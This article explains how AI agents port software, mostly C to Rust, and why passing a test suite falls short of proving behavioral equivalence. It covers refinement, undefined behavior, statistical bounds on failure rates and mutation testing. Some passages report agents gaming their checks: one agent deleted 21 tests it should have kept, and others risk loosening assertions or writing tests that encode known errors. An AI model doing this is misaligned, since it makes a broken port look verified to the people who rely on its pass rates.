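# Test-suite pass rates and behavioral equivalence in software translated by AI agents

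## How agents translate software and why tests became the judge

Software translation, or porting, means rewriting a working program in another programming language so that the new version does what the old one did. The usual evidence of success is that the new version passes the tests the original's developers wrote. Whether a translation that passes every test is the same program mattered less when ports were rare. In a guide to code migration, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, estimates that moving a million lines of code used to cost $3 to $4 million and take four years of engineering. According to the guide, individual developers at the company moved ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines to new languages in one month of 2026.

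AI agents did most of that work. An agent here is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results until it reaches a goal. The original is the source program, and the version in the new language is its translation. A translation's pass rate is the share of test cases it passes, and announcements of ports tend to lead with this figure. The million-line port of Bun, a JavaScript runtime, passed Bun's whole existing test suite before the team merged it. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six interpreters (programs that run other programs) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines and report that all six translations pass 100% of the provided tests.

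### What a test checks

A test case sets up some data, runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. This comparison is called an assertion, and the test fails if the assertion is false. A test suite is a collection of test cases.

*Writing Automated Tests*, a chapter of the standard handbook The Rust Programming Language, gives a small example with a function that decides whether one rectangle can hold another. One test asserts that an 8 by 7 rectangle can hold a 5 by 1 rectangle, and a second asserts that the smaller cannot hold the larger. Both pass. The chapter then introduces a bug by changing the greater-than sign in the comparison of widths to a less-than sign. The first test now fails, and the test runner prints the test's name, the line and the failed assertion. The second test still passes because the unchanged comparison of heights is enough to give the right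 answer for that input.

In software testing, an oracle is whatever is used to decide whether an output is right. Often it is a recorded answer, such as 4 for the sum of 2 and 2. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) record each test's command-line arguments, input text, environment variables, expected output and error messages, and return code, which signals success or failure. An extended version of their format also records the files that the program created, changed or deleted. Translated software offers a second kind of oracle, because the original program still runs. A tester can give both programs the same input and compare the results. Hassnain (2026) uses this method in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* to check translations that other researchers have released.

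Tests also differ in how much of a program they run. A unit test exercises one module in isolation and, as The Rust Programming Language's *Test Organization* explains, can test private code that outside code cannot use. An end-to-end test runs the finished program, for instance by typing a command and checking what appears on the screen. After a port, a unit test may call an internal function that no longer exists because the translation is laid out differently, but an end-to-end test can still run if the new program accepts the same commands.

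### C, Rust and the TRACTOR program

Most of the research concerns a single pair of languages. One of them, C, dates from the 1970s and gives programmers direct control of memory. They must release each block of memory they reserve and never write past its end. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, gives the example of a C program that copies a password from the command line into an eight-byte space and sets a flag if the password is correct. A long enough input overflows the space and overwrites the flag, so the program can accept someone who does not know the password. According to Wallach, roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems exploit memory errors in C or C++.

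Rust prevents this class of error at compile time. Its compiler, the tool that turns program text into something a computer can run, tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and rejects code that breaks the ownership rules. Code that follows these rules is called safe Rust. Some legitimate programs can't follow them, so the language provides the keyword `unsafe`. The Rust Programming Language's *Unsafe Rust* lists five operations that the keyword allows. The most important for translated C is following a raw pointer, a bare memory address whose validity the compiler cannot confirm. A translation that consists largely of unsafe blocks compiles and runs but keeps many of C's weaknesses. Even safe Rust doesn't guarantee that a program computes the right thing. The compiler can confirm that a function called `add_two` takes and returns an integer, but tests are needed to check whether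 it adds 2 or 10.

C and Rust code can call each other through a foreign-function interface (FFI), a convention for defining functions in one language so that code in another can use them. A Rust program can declare a C function and call it, and a C program can call a Rust function that carries the right annotations. A team can therefore replace a C library piece by piece while the rest of the program stays in C, and tests for the old library can run against the new one. But a drop-in replacement must keep the function names and signatures of the original, and Okhravi and colleagues point out that this requires some unsafe code where the two languages meet.

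C-to-Rust became the most studied case largely because of TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a program of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024) announced the program, and Wallach manages it. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, the program aims for automatic translation with the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer, which would remove the whole class of memory errors from old C programs. Translating by hand would be too expensive. Wallach cites one industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Six teams started work in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Okhravi and colleagues work, tests their translators, partly on programs the teams have never seen. Hassnain counts 34 C-to-Rust systems, public by the end of October 2026, that use a language model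 and report a success rate from an automated check.

### Three ways to translate

The oldest approach is rule-based. Programmers write a rule by hand for each construct of the source language, and a tool applies the rules. C2Rust, the best-known example, converts C line by line. Okhravi and colleagues show its translation of a "Hello World" program, in which three lines of C become eleven lines of Rust that call C's own printing function from inside an unsafe block. Nitin, Lemos do Valle and colleagues (2025) describe such output as almost always correct, but unsafe and very unlike the Rust that people write. Galois, which hosts C2Rust on its own site, is at least as critical of the output in *CRISP & CLEAR*.

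The exceptions can be severe. Schesch and Ernst, in *Agentic translation of C to Rust*, ran C2Rust on a cryptographic library in which different files declare the same function with different return types. C2Rust copied both declarations literally, and the translation compiled but failed every test.

A second approach uses a language model to translate one function at a time. The system first fixes each function's signature, meaning the types of its inputs and result, then prompts the model for each body and assembles the pieces. This is more likely to produce good Rust. But a model given only one function has little chance to make changes that span the program, such as replacing a data structure that forty other functions use.

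Agents work on the whole program. Schesch and Ernst distinguish three ways of using a model. A query is one prompt and one response. A conversation is a series of queries in an order set by a script. An agent gets a goal, tools and a way to verify success, and it chooses its own steps. Their translator, which scored higher than earlier systems on one public benchmark, gives an agent all the C files at once. The agent may reorganize modules and replace C's hand-built linked lists with Rust's standard growable array, and on large projects it delegates work to subagents. Under its instructions, it must reproduce bugs in the C code rather than fix them.

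Wallach compares Rust translations of a C program that greets whoever the user names on the command line. The C2Rust version reproduces the original's bugs, so if the C program crashes when the name is missing, the translation does too. A handwritten version in good Rust style prints the greeting with an empty name. Most readers would prefer the handwritten version, but both would pass a suite in which every test supplies a name.

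### One pass through the repair loop

First drafts are seldom right, however a system produces them, so most of the systems in Hassnain's survey use a repair loop, in which the model runs a check, reads the failures and revises the translation. *ReCodeAgent*, by Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, presents a repair loop that works across several language pairs.

One agent studies the source program and picks replacements for the libraries it uses. Another plans the translation so that each function comes after the functions it depends on, and creates a skeleton of the new project with every function empty. A translator agent then fills in the skeleton and translates the tests.

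Next the project has to compile. Many early failures happen at this stage because Rust is stricter than C. Ibrahimzada and colleagues describe an earlier agent's translation in which some calls to a function that writes a single character passed it an integer, while others passed a character. C allows this, but Rust treats the two as different types, so the build failed. The compiler's error messages show where such a conflict is, so an agent can usually work directly from them.

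Once the program builds, a separate validator agent runs the tests. It collects the failures into a report that gives the name of each failed test, perhaps the two values that should have matched, and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the test failed. The validator also writes tests for functions that no existing test covers and runs them in both languages to check that the results agree. The translator reads the report, revises the code and returns it to the validator. The loop ends when everything passes or after five rounds.

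Other systems cut the work into smaller pieces. The repair agent in *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) receives one failing test and its output. It reruns the test to confirm the failure, finds the test in the code, traces the fault, makes a change and runs the test again. Its instructions are to stop as soon as that test passes and not to waste time reading the others. The loop in *SpeC2Rust* (2026) uses the C program as its oracle. It runs the original test scripts on both programs and passes a condensed list of the differences to the model. The loop ends when the Rust compiles and passes all the end-to-end tests, so any translation that meets this condition has a perfect pass rate on those tests.

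Feedback from tests makes a large difference. Schesch and Ernst reproduce the leaderboard of CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects with tests for their Rust translations. When OpenAI's GPT-5 could repair its work only from compiler errors, 92 of the translations compiled but only 43 passed all their tests. With test failures as feedback, 70 passed. About half of the translations in the first setting therefore compiled but still did something wrong, so a successful build is weak evidence that a translation is correct.

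### Why the tests decide

Teams need a way to decide when a port is finished, and few could compare a million lines of new code with the old by eye. Tests are the obvious choice because many large projects already have them, written by people who understood the source program. A well-built test also gives the same result each time it runs, so nobody needs to argue about it. Anthropic's guide calls the suite a "built-in referee", against which a model can work for days without a person to arbitrate. Each failure joins a queue of work that hundreds of agents can take from in parallel.

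The old tests do not always fit the new program. Anthropic recommends first separating tests that work through external calls, which can run against both versions after some rewriting, from tests that depend on internals, which will not carry over. The system in *ORBIT* (2026) translates the C test suite into Rust, which can introduce errors into the tests themselves. Ibrahimzada and colleagues found such an error in a published suite that its makers had validated. A Java test passed two strings to a function, but its Python version passed a single list, and this mistake made the test fail.

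Translation systems also differ in who may edit the tests. Ibrahimzada and colleagues keep translation and validation in separate agents because a single agent might loosen an assertion instead of repairing the code. The instructions in *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* let the repair agent change "test code or production code as appropriate". Before relying on a test suite, Anthropic checks that it passes on the original program and fails on a deliberately broken copy.

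Some programs have no adequate test suite. When Mike Krieger of Anthropic moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript, he had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions and compared the results. Agents fixed the differences until all seven matched. Claude then designed a larger end-to-end suite, ran it overnight four times in a row, and fixed what broke. Wallach notes that legacy codebases tend to lack sophisticated tests, so old C code often needs this kind of help. Even respectable projects can have limited tests. Those for fileupload, a Java library in the ReCodeAgent study, run only 38.7% of its lines.

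Okhravi and colleagues call their benchmark's standard of correctness "empirical" and "test-based", and say it does not prove that two programs have the same meaning. Wallach considers evidence of equivalence harder to produce than the translation itself. He also asks what equivalence would mean when the old code is the only specification anyone has.

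## What it means for two programs to behave the same

A compiler, like a translator, must turn one program into another without changing what the program does. Researchers who prove compilers correct have a precise definition of success, which also applies to translation from C to Rust.

### Refinement

Call the source program S and its translation T. Let D be the set of inputs on which S is well defined and which meet any preconditions its authors stated, for instance that a list must not be empty. For an input x, write S(x) for the set of behaviors that S can show on x, and T(x) for the set that T can show. A behavior is everything observable about one run, such as its output and exit code. The translation is behaviorally equivalent to the source program if

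T(x) ⊆ S(x) for every x in D.

A translation is a refinement of the source program if, on every legitimate input, the source could also have done whatever the translation does. Refinement is one-directional, so "equivalence" is slightly loose, but it is the term most of the translation literature uses.

If S has only one possible behavior on each input, T must show exactly that behavior. But the C standard often allows several. Suppose a C program adds the results of two functions, the first of which prints "a" and the second "b". The standard does not fix which call comes first, so the program may print "ab" or "ba". Rust always evaluates the left operand first, so a direct translation can print only "ab". If equivalence required equal sets of behaviors, this translation would fail because it is more predictable than the original. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*,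 rejects equality as "too strong to be usable" because every C compiler also has to choose an order.

Every behavior of T must also be a behavior of S. If the rule were only that T can do whatever S can do, T could also do things that S never would. Crashes and endless loops have to count as behaviors too. Otherwise, a translation that hung on every input would have no behaviors and would satisfy the rule, because the empty set is a subset of every set. *Denotation-based Compositional Compiler Verification* (2024) explicitly allows T to run forever only if S can.

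The restriction to D deals with source programs that can go wrong. Leroy describes a program that divides by a variable and never uses the result. If the variable is zero, the division is undefined behavior, meaning the language standard places no requirement on what the program does. A compiler can reasonably delete the unused division, even though this removes a possible failure. Leroy therefore requires refinement only for source programs that can never go wrong. Few old C programs would qualify, so applying the condition to each input separately, as D does, is more practical.

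A finer version of the rule compares runs step by step. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) describes the version used for CompCert, Leroy's verified C compiler. A run of the compiled program must match some run of the source program, either to the end or until the source program reaches undefined behavior. For example, if a program prints a heading and then reads past the end of an array, the compiled version must still print the heading.

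### Inputs, observables and the reference

The formula does not specify which inputs belong to D, what is observable, or where the allowed behaviors S(x) come from. The source of S(x), called the reference, could be the C standard, one compiled copy of the program, or a file of recorded answers.

*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) makes all three choices explicit. Its running example is a C function that copies a list of integers, sorts the copy and checks whether any two neighbors are equal. The user states which inputs are valid, here any list short enough for the machine. The C and Rust versions receive the same list, each in its own language's memory layout. The comparison covers the true-or-false answer and the final contents of the original list, in case either function changed it. The reference is the C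 program after compilation to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the Clang C compiler and the Rust compiler share.

Kim and colleagues compare lists as lists rather than as bytes in memory, because the two languages store the same data differently. In *RustAssure*, Bai and Palit (2025) give a related reason for ignoring a pointer's numerical value, which is that the value is an address and two correct programs will usually put the same object at different addresses.

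However, a comparison that leaves out too much hides real differences. Bai and Palit translated a C function to Rust that decodes one character of text. It returns the character's length, or -1 if the text is invalid, and writes the character to a separate location. Given the invalid bytes C2 41 (in hexadecimal), both versions return -1, but the C version writes C2 to that location and the Rust version writes 02. The library's own tests check only the return value for invalid text, so they don't detect this difference.

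Other projects use different criteria for equivalent behavior. *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) translates short solutions to programming-contest problems and compares only their printed output. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) translates eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel and have no printed output to compare.

| Work | Inputs | Observables | Reference |
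|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | All inputs the user declares valid | Return value and data reachable through the arguments | The C program compiled to LLVM IR |
| Dasu and colleagues | All inputs, assuming that calls to the kernel succeed and unwritten memory reads as zero | Return value, stored kernel tables, emitted events | The compiled C program |
| Hassnain | Generated inputs with no undefined behavior found | Return values, output, error messages, exit code, files, callbacks | The C program as GCC and Clang build it for 64-bit Linux |
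| Okhravi and colleagues | Written test cases without known undefined behavior | Output, error messages, return code, library state, file changes | The C program as Clang builds it on the test machine |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 to 200 generated inputs per program | Printed output, ignoring differences in spacing | Outputs recorded from the C program |

The choice of which inputs and outputs to compare changes how many defects a study reports. Hassnain tested one system's integer functions on arguments from 0 to 512, so the defect count leaves out six more functions that differ from the C code only on negative or larger numbers. Hassnain also records differences that affect only error messages but does not class them as defects, though a user whose scripts read those messages might.

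### What equivalence is not

Two programs can be equivalent even if their code looks different or they run at different speeds. In Kim and colleagues' example, the C code loops over an index, while the Rust code uses a library method that goes through neighboring pairs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, measured the Rust version of Bun as roughly 2% to 5% faster than the original Zig version, and hardly anyone would call that a change in behavior. But if a controller must respond within a millisecond, its response time counts as part of its behavior.

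Memory safety is also separate from behavioral equivalence, since safe Rust can still compute the wrong result. Liu and colleagues ran several translators on 104 contest programs and found that memory safety and correct output did not go together. The rule-based C2Rust gave the right output for 100 of them, but every file it wrote contained unsafe code. PtrTrans, which works out how the C program uses its pointers before a model writes the Rust, produced 98 programs that compiled, but only 11 that gave the right output. PtrTrans was built for whole projects, so these results may understate how well it works.

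Equivalence is also stricter than meeting a specification. In Leroy's example, the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7, and the new program prints 11. Both meet the specification, but the new program does not refine the source program. If the source program printed 8, a faithful translation would also print 8 and fail the specification.

Behavioral equivalence is most easily confused with passing the same tests. *SpeC2Rust* reports complete semantic equivalence for eight projects because their translations pass the original end-to-end tests. Liu and colleagues explicitly define equivalence as matching output on a representative set of tests, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Under this definition, the verdict depends on which tests are chosen. In one of their runs, nine translations passed the two or three example tests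 used during repair but failed the larger set of 10 to 200. These translations were never equivalent to the original C in the sense of refinement, and the larger set happened to contain exposing inputs, on which the difference is visible.

### Undefined behavior and the exclusion rules

The C standard leaves some results open in three ways. It places no requirements on undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array. For unspecified behavior, such as the order of the two function calls above, it allows several results, and the compiler need not document which it picks. Implementation-defined behavior, such as the result of shifting the bits of a negative number to the right, is similar, except that the compiler must document its choice.

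Refinement can account for undefined, unspecified and implementation-defined behavior. Inputs that trigger undefined behavior fall outside D. When behavior is unspecified, S(x) contains several allowed results. When it is implementation-defined, the allowed result depends on the reference. If the reference is a particular compiler, only the result documented for that compiler is allowed.

Applying this to real code takes more work. For the re-test of eleven translators, which found defects in the output of all of them, Hassnain wrote five rules. A divergence does not count if it occurs only

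- where the C has undefined behavior;
- on inputs that break a precondition stated in the original's names, comments or documentation;
- in a value that the C standard leaves unspecified;
- in a callback that frees memory;
- when the C passes a negative number to a reading or printing format meant for unsigned numbers.

The second rule excludes, for example, calls that give a range whose minimum is larger than its maximum.

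No tool detects all undefined behavior, so Hassnain combines several checks. The C program must run cleanly under sanitizers, which are compiler features that report memory errors and many undefined operations as they happen. It must give the same result at three levels of compiler optimization, because a program that reads uninitialized memory often gives different results at different levels. The result must also not depend on whether the compiler treats the type `char` as signed. Two cases that should have failed these checks still passed, and Hassnain removed them by hand. In one, the C program read stale memory and the sanitizers missed it.

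The exclusions reduced the candidate defects from 180 to 160. The first two rules removed twelve and the others removed three. Another four were hangs or failed builds, and one had no cause that Hassnain could confirm. So the exclusions do not determine the overall result, although some are debatable. Hassnain added the last three rules after seeing the cases they cover. An AI assistant applied the labels, and when an author relabeled twelve cases without seeing the assistant's labels, the two disagreed twice about whether a case should count. The rules also treat implementation-defined behavior inconsistently, because they count a translation as defective if it shifts a negative number differently from GCC and Clang, but not if the difference depends on whether `char` is signed.

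A translation can satisfy the strict definition and still be unacceptable to people who have used the original program for years without trouble. C2SaferRust, one of the systems in the re-test, translated `uniq`, a standard utility that removes repeated lines, and the translation crashes with a memory fault. Hassnain does not count the crash, because whenever the C version of `uniq` reads input, it adds zero to a null pointer, which the C17 standard leaves undefined. D therefore contains none of the inputs that `uniq` reads, and any translation would satisfy the definition on them.

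Okhravi and colleagues avoid this result by using a different reference. Under their principle that "C means what LLVM does", the correct behavior is whatever the program does when Clang compiles it on the test machine. If the compiled program reliably gives a certain output, the Rust should give it too, even if the output comes from undefined behavior. By this standard, the crash of `uniq` is a defect.

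Their choice can require a translation to preserve an accident of compilation, since another compiler, or the same one with other settings, may produce a different result. Kim and colleagues describe a related difficulty in their proofs. When a compiler replaces undefined behavior in the C code with some definite behavior, a translation that is correct by the standard can fail a comparison with the compiled program. In practice, Okhravi and colleagues exclude test cases with known undefined behavior from their automatic scores and assess them informally. They rank preserving the C program's behavior above silently changing it, which they consider the worst way to handle such a case. They also mention an explicit error as a competing approach and say that the best answer is unclear.

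### Stack limits, chance and quirks

In Bun's port, one test failed although the new program was arguably better. The test builds a document in TOML, a format for configuration files, with 25,000 tables nested inside one another, and expects Bun's parser to raise a RangeError. Each level of nesting uses more of the stack, the area of memory that holds the function calls in progress, and the Zig version ran out of stack. Sumner explains that Rust's compiler marks the point at which each local variable is no longer needed, so that LLVM can reuse its space. The Rust parser needed less stack, so it reached the end of the document and returned the nested tables, and the test failed because the parser didn't raise the expected error.

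Whether the translation refines the source program here depends on which reference it is compared with. The build of Bun that the team had been shipping always raised the error on this input, so the Rust version diverges from that build. But the limit came from the stack's size and how the compiler used it, not from the rules of TOML, and with a larger stack the Zig parser could also have finished. If the reference is the Zig source code on any reasonable machine, success is one of the behaviors it allows. This second reading seems better, since the test's name describes the expected behavior as throwing an error "instead of crashing", and the Rust version did not crash. Someone who relied on the error to reject hostile documents could still object.

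Programs that involve chance are also harder to compare, because one run of each shows only one member of S(x) and one of T(x). If the C prints "ba" and the Rust prints "ab", a simple comparison reports a difference even though the translation is correct. If the outputs match, the translation might still do something forbidden on the next run. One translation in Hassnain's re-test replaced C's random-number function in genann, a small neural-network library. The new numbers differ from the original's, but the C standard does not specify the sequence, so the third rule excludes the difference. A user who had saved a particular sequence to reproduce an old experiment would still notice the change.

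Users may rely on a program's quirks, meaning behavior that nobody promised. Long-lived software accumulates many quirks, and people adapt their scripts to them. Equivalence requires a translation to preserve a quirk only if the quirk is observable and the reference determines it. If the reference is the language standard, it may not specify a quirk of the compiled program, and if it is the manual, it may contradict what the program does.

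### When the old program is wrong

Under this definition, a translation must reproduce the source program's behavior, including its bugs. Hassnain applies the definition consistently. His2Trans, another system in the re-test, translated a small string library called buffer, and in one place the Rust gives the correct result where the C does not. Hassnain still counts this as a defect because the C is the oracle. In 12 of the 160 defects, the Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded answer instead of the C.

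Some of the recorded answers come from AdaTrans. Its repair loop compares each translation with expected outputs stored for the problem, while its final evaluation uses outputs that Liu and colleagues recorded by running the original C programs. Hassnain found that, for seven of the 100 problems whose translations build, the C program does not reproduce the stored outputs. A faithful translation of any of these seven would fail the loop's tests, and the model would keep revising it, though it could pass only by departing from the C program's behavior. Hassnain found defects in nine of the 100 translations, and three of the nine follow the stored outputs instead of the C program.

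Those three are wrong as translations of the C programs, but they may be correct solutions to the contest problems. Running the two programs side by side cannot settle whether they are. In effect, AdaTrans's loop optimized for one reference while the evaluation used another.

Such cases reflect a dispute about what a port should preserve. One side holds that the old program is the specification, because it defines the behavior for every input, which hardly any written document does, and because users depend on what it does, whatever its authors meant. This side also argues that if a translator may correct apparent bugs, a reviewer who finds a difference can no longer tell whether it is a correction or a mistake. Schesch and Ernst's rule that agents must reproduce bugs in the original C code fits this view, as does Sumner's plan to port Bun with as few changes in behavior as possible.

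The other side judges equivalence by intended behavior. Dasu and colleagues give the most persuasive examples. The program bashreadline, which reports the commands that users type, puts each command into an 84-byte record without clearing the record first, so a short command leaves old memory contents at the end. Those contents included kernel addresses, which Linux randomizes to make attacks harder. Another program, filetop, exposed about four kilobytes of neighboring kernel memory for each file name. A Rust port that reproduced these leaks would need unsafe code and would defeat the purpose of moving to Rust. Developers have since acknowledged and fixed eight of the nine bugs that the project found, so there was little doubt about the intended behavior in those cases.

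Sumner lists 128 bugs that exist in the last Zig version of Bun but not in the first Rust version, and few users would want them back. He also lists 19 regressions that the port introduced. A program that compared the two versions would report both fixes and regressions as differences. Telling them apart requires a person who knows what Bun is supposed to do, or a document that describes it.

Heimdall combines the two positions. It requires the Rust to match the C wherever calls to the kernel succeed, and it treats memory that the C never wrote as zero. A translation may therefore clear bashreadline's record and still count as equivalent. This allowance does not help when a bug affects ordinary runs. For example, biostacks uses the size of a pointer instead of the size of a 16-byte name, so it cuts command names short. A correct Rust version shows the full name and fails the comparison. A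 language model then judges whether the C or the translation is at fault. Repair continues automatically if the model finds the fault in the translation, but stops for a developer to decide if it finds the fault in the C. Proving equivalence after that requires correcting the C and comparing the Rust with the corrected version.

The more convincing answer is to fix the C program before comparing it with the translation. The C program remains the reference, its history shows every intended change, and any remaining difference is a translation error. This requires someone with the authority to say what the program was meant to do. Of the nine bugs, the only one still unfixed is in BMC, a project inactive since 2021, and its proposed correction is still awaiting review.

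## What a pass rate can and cannot establish

A perfect pass rate describes a finite number of runs, but equivalence covers every input on which the source program is well defined. To get from one to the other, a team has to assume four things:

- The tests sample the inputs that matter.
- Their assertions check every observable.
- The tests are independent of the translation.
- Nobody altered the tests.

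Bun's port comes closer to meeting these conditions than most. Sumner reports 60,624 tests on Debian Linux, containing 1,386,826 assertions, with no test skipped or deleted. The suite is written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so nobody had to translate it. Sumner also checked by hand that the tests were running, but the port still introduced 19 known regressions.

### How each assumption fails

A test suite contains the inputs that somebody thought of. A thousand more tests that each supply a name to Wallach's greeting program would not show what the program does when no name is given.

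Even when a test runs an input that would expose a difference, its assertions may check the wrong thing or nothing at all. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, replaced every function body with a stub that does nothing and counted the tests that still passed, which they call vacuous. In suites that coding agents wrote for 240 open-source projects, vacuous tests were least common in Python and most common in Rust. Other tests check the requested behavior properly but not other constraints on the change. *SWE-Gate* (2026), which concerns bug repairs rather than translations, ran a second suite that checked such constraints on 644 patches that had passed their functional tests. Of these, 221 (34.3%) failed.

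For tests to be independent, whoever writes them should, among other things, not share the translator's misunderstandings. If an agent misreads a C function and then writes a test from the same misreading, the translation passes. Pasternak and colleagues found a faulty oracle in the finished suite in 11.1% of 675 runs in which OpenAI's Codex wrote tests. Some of these tests preserved behavior that Codex, in its reasoning, had identified as an error. Recording the source program's bugs is useful in a port, but a test that records what the translation does is no evidence of equivalence, because the translation is bound to pass it.

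Translating the original tests avoids some of this, and the expected values mostly survive. When Ibrahimzada and colleagues had agents translate 1,484 tests, 98.54% of the assertions that compare two values kept the same expected value. But a translated suite can still be weaker than the original. On 50 projects that Pasternak and colleagues moved from C++ to Rust, the human-written C++ tests caught 56% of planted bugs on average, and the agents' Rust versions caught 49% to 51%. The C++ and Rust suites ran against bugs planted in different code, so a gap of this size may not mean much. Losses on some individual projects were much larger than the averages suggest. In the worst case, all three agents' translated suites lost nearly 70% of the original's ability to catch planted bugs.

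Independence also requires that nobody used the tests to shape the translation, and a repair loop does exactly that.

Agents sometimes change or remove tests. During one translation in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026), an agent deleted 21 tests that it should have carried over, and the human supervisor had to order them restored.

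### What n clean runs can show

Suppose that all four assumptions hold and that each test is an independent random draw from real use. Let p be the probability that an input drawn this way makes the translation do something the source program does not allow. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) study 1 − p, which they call operational reliability, and stress that it depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the program.

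One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a perfect score would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which that luck has less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n rule to surgeons who have seen more than 30 patients without a given complication.

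For 200 tests, the bound is 1.5%. For Bun's 60,624 tests, it is about 49 failures per million inputs, so a service that handled ten million requests a day could fail on nearly 500 of them without contradicting the test results. Assertions in one test share a single setup and often a single run, so they are far from independent, and using all 1.4 million as n would give a misleadingly low bound of about 2 per million.

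No number of failure-free runs brings the upper bound on the failure rate to zero. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion failure-free runs. *STADS* (2018), a statistical framework for fuzzing, quotes an older judgment that the region beyond 100 million such runs will probably always be untestable.

Real test suites do not meet even the conditions for the weaker bounds. Developers write tests for features, edge cases and bugs they have just fixed, and they copy old tests to make new ones. Choosing tests this way can help, since a test of an edge case may find a defect that a million ordinary inputs would miss, but nobody knows what distribution of inputs the suite represents. The figure of 49 per million is therefore what the number of tests could support under ideal conditions, and Bun's actual failure rate could be higher or lower.

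Random sampling can also miss rare failures. Ray and Thakkar describe a small safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more. Under their assumed pattern of use, only about 0.6% of inputs are that large, so a suite of 200 random tests would include none of them about a third of the time.

### A million inputs, none of them empty

Zopfli is a compression program from Google, with about 3,000 lines of C in 98 functions. *Syzygy* (2024) describes a system that translated it to Rust in about 15 hours, at a cost of about $2,500. To check the translation, the researchers ran the C and Rust versions on a million inputs, each between 10 and 10 million characters long. The translation eventually passed all of them. Taken at face value, this result would put the failure rate below 3 per million by the 3/n rule.

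Hassnain gave the translation an empty input. The C version writes a final block of compressed data because its loop always runs at least once, but the Rust version writes nothing.

None of the million inputs could have exposed this, since the shortest had 10 characters. The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the tests, which gives an empty input probability zero, although people do compress empty files.

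The comparison was also narrow, since the researchers checked only whether the two versions achieved the same compression ratio. When both versions compress an input to the same length, their ratios match even if one of the compressed files does not decompress, and an empty input has no meaningful ratio.

### When an attacker picks the input

A failure rate averaged over ordinary use doesn't measure security against attackers, who choose their inputs. For example, a translation error might make a login routine that compares 64-bit access codes accept one code it should reject. If users' codes are spread evenly, the routine would fail on about one input in 18 quintillion. Its measured reliability would be perfect, but anyone who reads the source could find that code and log in. Attackers can also run a fuzzer on their own copy of the program for as long as they like, searching for the one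 exploitable input they need.

Ray and Thakkar distinguish between whether any input fails and what share of real use fails. Counting passed tests gives evidence only about that share, whereas security usually depends on whether any failing input exists.

Wang and colleagues reintroduced 20 old vulnerabilities into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C. Their system then translated this version to Rust, and the translation passed all 187 provided tests. When they tried the known attacks and inspected the code, they found that 14 of the vulnerabilities were gone. Another four had become ordinary crashes or similar failures, which are less dangerous than corrupted memory. The other two remained, and both let a hostile script exhaust the stack and stop the interpreter. Most of the improvement came from Rust's safety rules and from changes in design. The translation would still have passed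 all 187 tests if all 20 vulnerabilities had survived in some form that the tests never triggered.

### Coverage and planted bugs

The number of tests in a suite is a poor guide to what they check, so developers use other measures to judge it. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is stricter because it measures whether each decision in the code has gone both ways. Syzygy's million inputs reached 95% line coverage and 83% branch coverage of the C program, and some of the code they missed handles errors that should never occur.

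Coverage is most informative when it is low, because tests cannot reveal a defect in code they never run. High coverage is less informative, because a line can run without any assertion checking its effect, or run correctly on one value and wrongly on another. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes compared thousands of test suites for large Java programs and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the ability to catch bugs after controlling for the number of tests. In 55.7% of the Codex runs that Pasternak and colleagues studied, there was no sign that anything had measured coverage, so the agent had passing tests but no record of which code they had skipped.

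Mutation testing checks the assertions as well. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the suite on the altered copy, called a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. The idea goes back to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward.

The rectangle function from The Rust Programming Language, which requires both the width and the height to be greater, makes a good worked example. The first of the five mutants below is the bug that the handbook introduces, and the original's answers are the ones its two tests expect:

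| Change | Can 8 by 7 hold 5 by 1? | Can 5 by 1 hold 8 by 7? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Yes | No | Both tests pass |
| Width: > becomes < | No | No | Killed |
| Height: > becomes < | No | No | Killed |
| Width: > becomes >= | Yes | No | Survives |
| Height: > becomes >= | Yes | No | Survives |
| "And" becomes "or" | Yes | No | Survives |

The two tests run every line of the function, so line coverage is 100%, but the mutation score is 40%. Each surviving mutant is a wrong program that passes both tests, so if an agent had produced one as its translation, the pass rate would have been 100%.

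The surviving mutants can also show which tests to add. An 8 by 7 rectangle should not hold an 8 by 1 rectangle, because the widths are equal. A test that asserts this kills the mutant with >= in the width comparison and the one with "or", which raises the score to 80%. A similar test with a 5 by 7 rectangle kills the last mutant.

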